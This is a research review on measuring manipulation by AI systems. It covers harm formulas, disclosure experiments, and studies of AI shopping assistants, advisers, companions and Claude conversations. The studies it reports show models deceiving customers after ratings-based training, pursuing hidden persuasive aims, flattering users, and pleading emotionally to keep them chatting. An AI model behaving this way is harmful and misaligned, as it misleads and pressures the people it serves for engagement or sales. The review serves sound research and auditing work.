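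But this works only if we judge autonomy by how the change happened, and many theories also rely on the person's approval. According to Pettigrew, liberals recognise that nobody chooses all their own ends, since family, friends and media shape everyone. Many therefore say that people are autonomous if they endorse their ends after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them. Pettigrew points out that by this criterion, a government that nudges someone into parenthood doesn't violate their autonomy, because the new parent sincerely endorses the result.

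Pettigrew still objects to such a nudge when the person had no settled view and would have decided against parenthood if asked to think about it. He argues that governments, and perhaps anyone else with great power over a person's life, shouldn't shape people's ends in this way. This objection could apply to the operator of a widely used AI assistant, but it concerns the influencer's power and doesn't show that the person lost any autonomy.

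Requiring people to endorse how their ends formed helps in some cases. Our user might enjoy gossip yet be dismayed to learn that the feed had created this taste in order to sell advertisements. But a user who had spent years with such feeds might not mind, and the feeds could be part of the reason.

Ignoring approval and looking only at the process creates the opposite problem. Children often come to love music because their parents play it at home, and nobody gives them reasons they can examine. If every change of this kind undermines autonomy, the autonomy condition can't distinguish the parents' influence from the recommender's.

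A better test is whether people can still revise the new preference. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* warns that an AI system acting for someone could pursue that person's stated objective while making it harder for them to change it. Children whose parents love opera usually hear other music and can reject opera at fifteen. But the user may be unable to reject gossip if the feed no longer shows anything else and long articles have become too hard to follow. This would be a loss of autonomy even if the user was delighted with the feed.

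However, a recommender could create a taste while leaving all these abilities intact. The user could go back to serious reading at any time but would never want to. A person who simply grew tired of serious books could be in the same position, so the difference has to lie in how the taste arose.

Asking people before the influence starts can reduce the risk of manufactured approval. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences should ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. The effects of months of gossip are harder to predict than the content of one film, but a new user could still say, "Tell me if I stop reading serious articles." The user could change their mind later, but the recommender would have to ask before assuming they had.

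## Measuring either harm without a full model of the target's values

An auditor of an AI system with millions of users can't find out what each of them wanted beforehand, wants now and would want on reflection, but may not need to. Almost anyone who pays for a pill that does nothing is worse off. An experiment can also show that people's choices depended on a hidden tactic without showing whether they chose well.

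### A formula for harm to interests

On the comparative definition of harm, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this into a formula. It starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way 80% survive, so survival rates can't distinguish the two. But only the second treatment kills people who would have recovered without it, about 10% of all patients.

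To measure harm, then, we have to ask what would otherwise have happened to the same people. For an action *a*, the harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*y′*</sub> P(*Y*<sub>*ā*</sub> = *y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

- *a* is what the influencer did, and *ā* is the default action, the one we compare it with.
- *x* is the context, meaning anything about the person or situation that the action couldn't change.
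- *y* is what actually happened, and *y′* is something that could have happened instead.
- P(*Y*<sub>*ā*</sub> = *y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) is the probability that *y′* would have followed the default action, given everything that did happen.
- *U* is the person's utility function, which puts a number on how good each outcome is for them.
- max{0, …} keeps the difference only if the person would have been better off. A matching formula for benefit keeps only the gains.

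In version (b), the assistant frightened a man into taking a drug that cut his ten-year risk of a stroke from 10% to 7%. Suppose avoiding a stroke is worth 100 points to him, and the fright, false belief and side effects together subtract 1 point. If the default action is to say nothing, 100 men like him fare as follows.

| Men | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Change for each |
|---|---|---|---|
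| 90 | No stroke (100) | No stroke (99) | −1 |
| 7 | Stroke (0) | Stroke (−1) | −1 |
| 3 | Stroke (0) | No stroke (99) | +99 |

The expected harm is 0.97 points per man and the expected benefit is 2.97. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the change in expected utility, which here is a gain of 2 points. The interest condition normally uses this net figure. One could also weight harm more heavily than benefit, as doctors tend to. If a point of harm counted for more than about three points of benefit, (b) would fail.

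The table assumes that the drug never causes a stroke. A trial in which strokes fell from ten in 100 to seven wouldn't prove this, because the drug might have prevented five strokes and caused two. The net gain would still be 2 points, but the expected harm would triple to 2.95. The formula therefore requires both data on what happened and a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about how actions lead to outcomes.

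### The default in the formula

The choice of default action can change the answer even when everyone agrees about the facts and the man's values. Suppose that he would have taken the drug after hearing the true figures, and that the fright and the false belief account for 0.4 of the 1 point. The assistant then left him 0.4 points worse off than honest advice would have, with no offsetting benefit.

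Richens and colleagues don't give a general rule for choosing the default. In their examples, the default usually depends on what we expect of the person who acts. A doctor who ignores guidelines and leaves a patient untreated harms the patient, but a passer-by with no duty of care only fails to help. An assistant that offers medical advice is more like the doctor, which is a good reason to compare (b) with honest advice.

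*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default utility instead of a default action. On this definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse for that person than the default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in European countries where they don't. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows what people disagree about.

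They also define strict harm, which adds the requirement that the alternative wouldn't have been worse. Suppose a self-driving car hits a safety fence, injuring its driver, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured the driver more badly. If those were its only options, it harmed the driver, but not strictly.

One of their objections to Richens and colleagues' account is that it can never count a default action as harmful. Suppose a company's standard script contains the false figure of 40%. If following the script is the default, the assistant can't harm anyone by doing so. Richens and colleagues can reply that the script is the wrong default. They compare treatment with no treatment in a similar case, where a doctor follows guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction.

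Both definitions can find harm even when a second manipulator would have caused the same loss. Suppose a chatbot sells a man a useless supplement, and a telephone salesman would otherwise have taken the same money an hour later. A simple comparison finds no harm, because the man would have lost the money anyway. Beckers and colleagues would hold fixed the fact that the salesman never called, so the man would keep his money if the chatbot stayed silent. A version of Richens and colleagues' formula gives the same result by ignoring the chatbot's effect on the salesman.

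Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition counts too many actions as harmful. In one of their cases, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and she has no obligation to give them. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. If the default is that nobody robs Bob, Alice has harmed him. By the same reasoning, a weather app would harm everyone who bought the useless supplement, because it could have warned them. A default action therefore seems better for judging influence, provided that the company doesn't get to choose it.

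### When every plausible utility function agrees

Both definitions still need the target's utility function, which an auditor will rarely know. But the auditor may know enough to rule some functions out. We could then call an influence harmful only if it lowers expected utility under every function that remains plausible.

Suppose an investment app moves a saver from one fund to another with identical holdings and a higher fee, leaving her with £99 instead of £100. This harms her on any utility function that rises with money. Now suppose the app moves her from a sure £100 to an even chance of £180 or £40. If her utility is linear, so that each extra pound is worth the same to her, the move is worth £10 to her, because the average of £180 and £40 is £110. If her utility is the square root of the amount, so that each extra pound is worth less than the last, her utility falls from 10 to (13.42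 + 6.32) / 2 = 9.87.

| Utility of an amount *m* | 100 → 99 | 100 → even chance of 180 or 40 | 100 → even chance of 150 or 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | −1 | +10 | −5 |
| √*m* | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.71 |
| *m*²/100 | −1.99 | +70 | +20.5 |

Only the signs can be compared between rows, because each function has its own scale. The fee has the same sign under every function, but the first gamble's sign varies, so the test is inconclusive for the gamble.

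A move can harm the target even when the test gives no verdict. To the saver with square-root utility, the first gamble is worth the same as a sure 97.4, so the move costs her the equivalent of 2.6. The test detects the fee, which costs her 1, but not this larger loss.

In the last column, whether the move counts as harmful depends on which utility functions the auditor considers plausible. The second gamble averages only 95, so it harms every saver who dislikes risk or is indifferent to it, but it benefits the person in the last row, who enjoys risk. An auditor who thinks nobody enjoys risking their savings can leave out that row and call the move harmful. If the auditor includes every conceivable utility function, nothing counts as harm, since somebody could want to be poor. If the auditor includes only one, they need a full model of the person's values to choose it.

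For the health assistant, agreement is easy to find in (c), where the man pays for a supplement that does nothing. In (b), he gains 3 points on average from the lower risk of a stroke, so he is worse off if the fright, the false belief and the side effects outweigh those 3 points. They plausibly could for someone who hates taking pills, so the test doesn't settle whether (b) is harmful.

### Using people's own choices

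Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, base a theory of welfare on a similar kind of agreement, but look for it in what a person chooses under different conditions, such as the order of the options, the default and the time of the choice. In their terms, a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if they never choose *y* when *x* is available. If the saver takes the cheaper fund however the app lists the two, it is better for her by this test. If she takes the gamble when the app stresses the possible gain but refuses it when the app stresses the possible loss, the test doesn't determine which choice is better for her.

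Bernheim and Rangel prove that, in simple cases, their approach is equivalent to requiring agreement across utility functions. Suppose the person's choices under each condition maximize some utility function, and any set of options can occur under any condition. Then the person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* exactly when all these functions rank *x* above *y*. The auditor no longer has to decide which functions are plausible, because they come from the person's choices.

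But this makes manipulation hard to detect. If the app gets the saver to choose the more expensive fund even once, and we count that choice, the cheaper fund is no longer unambiguously better for her. Successful manipulation would therefore remove the evidence of harm. Bernheim and Rangel mention leaving out situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker", but under the interest condition this is circular, because we would have to know which choices were manipulated before we could tell whether they were harmful.

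Their rule about mistakes avoids some of the circularity. They would exclude a choice if evidence other than the choice itself shows that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of a car, and nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. If the saver can't say what the more expensive fund charges, we can ignore her choice of it and look at what she chooses when she knows the fees.

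This method works for hidden fees and false figures but not for guilt trips. The son whose mother makes him feel guilty about the holidays understands his options, so the method treats his decision to visit as evidence that visiting is good for him.

### Money, reversed choices and regret

Researchers often have to use something easier to measure than utility. Money lost is the best proxy when two products differ only in price. It is much less reliable when they differ in other ways, because a higher fee may pay for something the saver wants, such as a fund that avoids tobacco companies. It also doesn't measure fear, lost time or damage to health.

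Reversed choices are useful evidence because people judge the loss by their own standards. The app could show savers the fee after the switch and let them go back for free. However, a saver who stays may just not have got round to leaving. Few of Gerver and colleagues' participants changed their donations when they had the chance, but the default may have influenced them in the same way the second time. Some choices can't be reversed. When people do change their minds, the reversal alone doesn't show which choice was better for them. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who plans one thing the day before and does another on the day. The earlier choice may be calmer, but the person may appreciate what is at stake only when the moment comes.

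Regret depends heavily on luck. If 100 savers take the even chance of 180 or 40, about 50 end up with 40, and many of them will regret it, including those for whom it was a good bet. The man in version (d), who had an unforeseeable reaction to a useful drug, may also regret following honest advice. A saver who never learns about the higher fee won't regret paying it, and an influence that changes what people want can also remove the regret.

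Satisfaction has similar problems. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied AI shopping assistants before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, but misleading claims had also become much more common. Bernheim argues more generally that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties.

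It may be better to ask people about a specific goal in advance. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. If someone says 10 hours and spends 40, the difference is some evidence of harm, and measuring it requires no general theory of what the person values. However, Meta is not the best organization to run this survey, because it earns money from the extra 30 hours.

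### Whether a choice depended on concealment

Tests for harm to autonomy don't have to settle whether people chose well. The simplest test would be to ask people whether anything influenced them, but Carroll and colleagues point out that people may be mistaken about how a system works, or say yes because the question suggests it. People can also misremember what they saw. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of the people who saw no AI label remembered seeing one.

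A better method is to compare groups. Suppose a shopping assistant earns a commission on extended warranties and sells them by posing as a neutral adviser and talking at length about breakdowns. Researchers randomly assign customers to four groups.

| What customers receive | Share who buy the warranty |
|---|---|
| No sales message | 20% |
| The true price and breakdown rate, stated plainly | 30% |
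| The sales message | 45% |
| The sales message, with its tactic disclosed | 25% |

The sales message raises purchases from 20% to 45%. Disclosure brings them down to 25%, so 20 points of the 25-point increase depended on concealment. The researchers can measure this without knowing whether the warranty is worth buying, but they need large groups. With 500 customers in each, the remaining 5 points would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so they might be due to chance.

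The 20 points need careful interpretation because fewer people bought the warranty after the disclosed message than after the plain facts alone, even though the disclosed message presumably contained some of the same facts. Some customers may have stopped trusting even what was true. Researchers could check this by attaching a similar warning to an honest message. If sales fell just as far, the warning would mostly be making people suspicious.

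In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers told the bot to use facts and evidence and to hide its aim. On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points when people received no disclosure and by 13.1 when a prominent label said that the content was AI-generated. It rose by 6.3 when a card also quoted the bot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim.

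The label probably had so little effect because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI system. A disclosure test is informative only if people learn something new from the disclosure. They did learn something new from the instructions, which removed about half of the effect. The other half is harder to interpret, since people may have found some of the arguments convincing even when they knew why the bot was making them. Also, no group answered the questions twice without talking to the bot, so some of the change may have happened anyway.

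*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. In the study, 488 people sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface named the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation and explained how these might affect them. Those people's beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective. This model used emotional tactics, which may depend more on concealment than presenting evidence does. But the interface also gave more help, including explanations of the possible harm, so the two results don't show which kind of tactic depends more on concealment.

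Disclosure can also fail when the tactic is already obvious. In an early version of the interface, the model was so pushy that people recognized the tactic and had little reason to look at the warnings. Smith and colleagues therefore made the model subtler. They also cite earlier findings that people can feel more pressure to follow advice after learning to distrust it.

That is the test's main weakness as a measure of autonomy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a man who cooks badly and tells his wife to eat his food or he will hurt himself. She already knows what he is doing, so a note explaining the tactic would change nothing. If 45% of people gave in to such a threat both before and after disclosure, the test would show that none of the effect depended on concealment. To measure this kind of influence, researchers have to remove the pressure and see how many people still make the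 same choice.

Comparing choices also misses people who would have chosen the same thing anyway. A man in version (b) who would still have taken the drug after hearing the true figures doesn't show up in the comparison, although he based his decision on a false number.

### Whether a message varies with the truth

Another test is to examine the message instead of the choice. Suppose a hotel site has 1,000 listings, of which 100 have only two rooms left. It puts "only two left" on 60% of those 100 listings and 60% of the other 900, so the message is true on 60 listings and false on 540. A traveller who sees it has a 60 in 600, or 10%, chance that it is true, the same as before seeing it. The message therefore carries no information, so if it makes people book faster, it does so because they wrongly think it is informative.

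If the site instead showed the message on 90% of the true listings and 5% of the false ones, it would appear on 90 true listings and 45 false ones, so the chance that it was true would be about 67%. An auditor can calculate this from the site's records without knowing what any traveller wants.

Liang and colleagues did something similar with Llama-3-8b, a small language model, as a shopping assistant. They varied whether the product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. They recorded how often the assistant said the product had the feature.

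| What the assistant's information showed | Said it had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before the training, the assistant was about seven times as likely to say this when the product had the feature as when it lacked it. Afterwards, it was only 1.4 times as likely. If half of such products have the feature, a customer who believed the assistant would have been right about 88% of the time before the training and 59% afterwards.

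A model could also give such answers because it was confused about the products. To rule this out, Liang and colleagues compared what the model asserted with the probability it assigned to the statement in a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the two. It is near 0 when the model's claims closely follow its estimates and near 1 when the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The model's estimates of what was true changed little, but they had less effect on what it told customers.

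The index doesn't depend on whether the correlation is positive or negative, so a consistent liar gets the same score as an honest speaker. A site that put "only two left" on exactly the listings with plenty of rooms would also score near 0. An auditor therefore has to check the direction of the relationship as well as its size.

A more serious gap is that true statements can mislead. An assistant might truthfully say that a fund has had strong returns but leave out its high risk. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, such selective truths did the most damage to customers' decisions after training, more than unsupported claims did. The damage associated with each one nearly doubled. To catch them, an auditor would have to test the impression a message gives. If the assistant praises past returns equally often for risky and safe funds, customers can't learn anything about risk from the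 praise, even if it is always true.

The test doesn't apply well to pressure, which can rely on true statements. A man who threatens to hurt himself if his wife won't eat may be telling the truth, and a chatbot can correctly tell a lonely user that nobody else is awake to talk to them.

### Deciding who counts as informed and unpressured

Researchers have to decide what to tell the customers in the comparison group. The true price and breakdown rate are obvious choices. It is less clear whether to include the shop's profit, or the fact that most owners never use the warranty. Telling customers everything, including 40 pages of terms, might leave them less able to decide. Researchers therefore have to judge which facts matter to a warranty buyer, and this brings back some assumptions about what buyers value.

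Deciding what counts as "unpressured" requires a similar judgement. If a sale really ends at midnight, telling customers so gives them a reason to hurry. If the shop chose the deadline only to make them hurry, the statement is still true, but researchers will disagree about whether to include it in the comparison.

The measured effect also depends on what the message is compared with. The assistant's sales message raised purchases by 25 points compared with no message, but by 15 compared with the plain facts. If rival shops' assistants persuade 40% of customers to buy, the difference between the shops is 5 points, and it would disappear if every shop used the same tactic. The same difficulty arises with recommenders, where Carroll and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender means a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all.

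For advice, the best comparison is usually with giving people the plain facts, because customers can reasonably expect an adviser to provide them. A company has reason to prefer a comparison with its rivals. Auditors can keep that preference from influencing the choice by publishing which comparison they will use, and which facts they will give people, before they run the experiment.

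## Whether the two harms occur together in people's use of AI

If influence that harms people's autonomy nearly always harmed their interests too, the choice between the two conditions would make little practical difference. Suppose an auditor finds manipulative tactics in 100 users' conversations with an assistant. A regulator who also required harm to interests would drop five cases if 95 of those users ended up worse off, but 60 cases if only 40 did.

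Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum expect the two harms to occur together, and so does Sunstein. Several recent studies of AI systems allow a partial test of this expectation, though most measure one harm much better than the other.

### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

The largest experiments, published by Akbulut and colleagues in March 2026, were nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave their view on a 0 to 100 scale, for example on how to divide money between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with half of these people, while for the other half they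 gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

Akbulut and colleagues used two proxies. For process harm, they counted the responses that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. For outcome harm, they measured changes in belief or behaviour. They used a language model to count the cues, and only in the policy studies, where they had checked its accuracy. The model found cues in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini was told to use them and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the covert goal.

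The instructions therefore more than tripled the cues. They had much less effect on how many people changed sides, among those who had started out on the other side:

| Subject | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, the difference between the two chat groups could easily be due to chance. In health, the difference was 14 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The instructed model was also better at strengthening people's existing views about the funds (49% against 42%). So the finding that more cues don't mean more success is best supported for policy, the only subject where anyone counted the cues. In health, the instructed model may have done better because of its tactics, or just because the other version was dull. Participants rated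 that version as less knowledgeable and less engaging.

Individual cues also had mixed results. People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned some group or raised doubts about the people and institutions around them. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for the number of tests they ran. The model may also have appealed to fear because a person was already resisting, in which case the fear wouldn't explain why the person wasn't persuaded. The language model that counted the cues was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones, and random errors would make any real association look weaker.

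### Why a changed belief is weak evidence of harm

Akbulut and colleagues say that a changed belief is a harmful outcome only if the change is bad for the person. Their experiments can't show whether it was, because the researchers chose which side the model argued for and neither side was plainly worse. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and had few side effects. If a scare story moved a cautious saver from the risky fund to the steady one, the researchers counted this towards outcome harm, although she may well have been better off. Her case would then resemble version (b) of the health assistant.

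The behavioural measures have the same weakness. In the finance study, British participants could keep an extra £1 or invest it, and the researchers told them an invested pound might double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, it would become about £1.17 on average, so a participant whom the model manipulated into investing would usually have made a good bet.

People can also change their minds because they heard a good argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call what they measured "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. They had a good reason not to measure harm more directly, since it would be unethical to do participants real damage.

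### Advisers with hidden aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring harm to interests. The researchers gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each, either about money or about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Every decision had four options, and the researchers had labelled one best and the other three harmful. The harmful purchases included products that were excessive or likely to make the buyer dependent on them, and the harmful ways of coping included self-blame.

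Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI advisers. One was neutral and tried to help them. The other two had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and one of these also had a list of established psychological tactics to use.

| Adviser | Money: moved to a harmful option | Money: moved to the best option | Emotions: moved to a harmful option | Emotions: moved to the best option |
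|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The increases in harmful choices correspond to values of Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the gap between two percentages, of 0.64 to 0.68. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the hidden-aim and neutral advisers on money, but the reported effect size fits the figures in the table.)

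In this study, participants relied on an adviser that was concealing its purpose, and they often ended up preferring a worse option. The two harms occurred together because the researchers told both manipulative advisers to promote harmful options. An adviser with a hidden aim of promoting the best option might have moved just as many people towards it. The researchers also decided which options to label harmful, and some people would dispute that venting one's emotions is a harmful way to cope. Since the decisions were hypothetical, nobody lost anything by them.

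Adding psychological tactics made no clear difference to how many people moved to a harmful option. This resembles the DeepMind result for policy, where many more cues barely increased success. But the study had only about 40 people for each adviser in each subject, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Shen and colleagues varied the aim of their manipulative model, giving it a harmful incentive with some participants and a prosocial one with others. The odds that a person's belief would move in the harmful direction were about twice as high in the groups with a harmful incentive, which suggests that the result depends partly on the aim of the tactics. However, Shen and colleagues measured beliefs, and it isn't always clear that the belief they treated as harmful would hurt anyone. One such belief was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, which may be true and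 useful for some lonely people to know.

### Pressure to stay, and flattery

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer users an artificial friend or partner. They had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, chat briefly and say goodbye, 200 times on each. Five of the apps responded to an average of 37.4% of these goodbyes with emotional pressure to stay. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never pressured the user to stay.

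To test whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. People stayed for another 16 seconds on average after the ordinary goodbye, 42 seconds when Jessie said "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", and 98 seconds when Jessie said it wanted to say one more thing before they went. The five messages increased the time people stayed by between 0.38 and 1.02 standard deviations.

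Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75.4% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. This is some evidence of lost control, since these people kept doing what they had just said they wanted to stop. But many were only being polite, and saying goodbye to a chatbot a second time is a very small loss of autonomy. The people who stayed longest were mostly curious about what Jessie would say. This gave them a reason to stay, although Jessie's messages were designed to create that curiosity and keep them there.

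The experiment doesn't show any harm to interests. Participants lost a minute or two, and the researchers later paid them for it. A user who stays up every night because a companion begs them not to go could lose a lot of sleep. But De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier evidence that talking to such companions relieves loneliness, so a longer conversation might do some users good. In a final experiment, the manipulative messages made people more likely to say that they would give up the app, with needy and coercive language having the largest effect. This shows that people dislike the tactics, but it doesn't show that the tactics make them worse off.

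Flattery is more pleasant, and its effects may be harder to notice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than human advisers. They also ran two experiments on conflicts between people. In the more realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either a flattering model or one less inclined to take their side. On a seven-point scale, the flattered participants felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. In the other experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict, and the differences were larger, at 2.07 and 1.34 points.

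The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so its users judged the conflict without some of the relevant reasons. This suggests some damage to their autonomy. It is less clear whether their interests suffered. Refusing to apologise can end a friendship, but it can also keep someone away from a bully. Some of the harm would also fall on the friend, which the interest condition doesn't cover. Everyone talked to one of the two models, so part of the gap between the groups may have arisen because the less agreeable model made people doubt themselves.

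### Real conversations and how users rated them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects outside the laboratory. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read and classify the conversations. They were looking for what they call disempowerment, where a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

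A transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an assistant that tells a user that the government really is plotting against them has severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential of this kind occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

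Signs that the damage had occurred were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720). In another 0.018% (about 270), they had taken an action that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something may never tell the assistant.

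These cases are the best evidence that the two harms occur together in ordinary use. Some users came to believe in conspiracies that the assistant had confirmed, and then ended relationships or lost money. Others sent messages that led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and said things like "it wasn't me". But the study can't show how often damage to autonomy leads to damage to interests, because it could identify only the users who revealed what had happened. It is also unclear whether all of these people were manipulated, because the assistant mostly agreed with suspicions they already had, often at their request.

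Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were well below average only where users had made value judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their values.

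The ratings fell only where people had noticed that something was wrong, which is further evidence that satisfaction is a poor measure of harm. The drop is less informative, though, because the researchers used regret as one sign of those cases, so low ratings were to be expected. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

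In experiments, people also rated flattering or manipulative AI favorably. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that model again. Between 76% and 87% of the people who talked to Sabour and colleagues' manipulative advisers found them helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral one. In the DeepMind policy studies, people rated the model's helpfulness at 4.24 out of 5 when it had instructions to manipulate them and 4.25 when it didn't.

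Training a model only to earn such ratings could therefore reward both harms, but companies also train on other signals. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

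### Which combinations have evidence

The table uses the same four cases as the health assistant, with an extra row for studies that didn't establish whether people ended up worse off.

| | No harm to autonomy | Harm to autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **No harm to interests** | (a) Neutral adviser, where people moved to the best option (Sabour and colleagues) | (b) No direct evidence |
| **Harm to interests** | (d) Neutral adviser, where people moved to a harmful option (Sabour and colleagues) | (c) Advisers with hidden aims (Sabour and colleagues); distorted beliefs and regretted messages (Sharma and colleagues) |
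| **Effect on interests unclear** | None of these studies | Manipulative cues (Akbulut and colleagues); harmful and prosocial incentives (Shen and colleagues); pressure to stay (De Freitas and colleagues); flattery (Cheng and colleagues) |

The evidence for (d) is weak. People who talked to the neutral adviser moved to a harmful option in 28.3% of the financial decisions, but its advice may not have been the reason.

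The more important gap is (b), where the two conditions disagree. Shen and colleagues' prosocial groups come closest to filling it, but nobody checked whether those participants benefited. The experiments on defaults and other nudges mostly measured how people felt. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models respect a user's unusual values, such as a fondness for palindromes, or steer the user towards a conventional benefit such as money. Steering a real person this way might be an example of (b), but a language model simulates the users in these tests, so no one gains or loses anything.

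An experiment with electricity tariffs could fill the gap. Researchers could use people's past bills to estimate each person's cheapest tariff. An assistant would then recommend that tariff to two randomly chosen groups, giving one the true figures and the other an exaggerated warning about rising prices. A third group would get no advice. After a year, the researchers would check the bills to see whether the warned group had saved money compared with the other two. People who followed the honest advice and paid more because their needs had changed would be examples of (d). An ethics committee might allow this, since the misleading advice would probably save people money and the researchers could correct it as soon as people had chosen.

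This experiment would show whether manipulation can benefit people, but not how often it does in practice, because the researchers would choose the assistant's aim. To measure how often it does, they would have to rate the tactics in a sample of real conversations and contact the users some weeks later. Users could say at the start what they hoped to achieve, and a separate team that didn't know how the assistant had behaved could check whether they had achieved it. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would include only about eight with severe potential to distort beliefs, so researchers would need to oversample these and adjust for it afterwards. They would also need the company's cooperation and the users' consent, and the users who fared worst might be the least likely to reply.

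## The harm threshold in the European Union's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans manipulation by AI systems only where it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. This condition can decide whether a system is legal, because auditors can often show that a system used manipulative tactics without being able to show that anyone ended up worse off.

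The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, both to companies that put an AI system on the market and to those that use one in their work. It has five elements:

1. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
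4. The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

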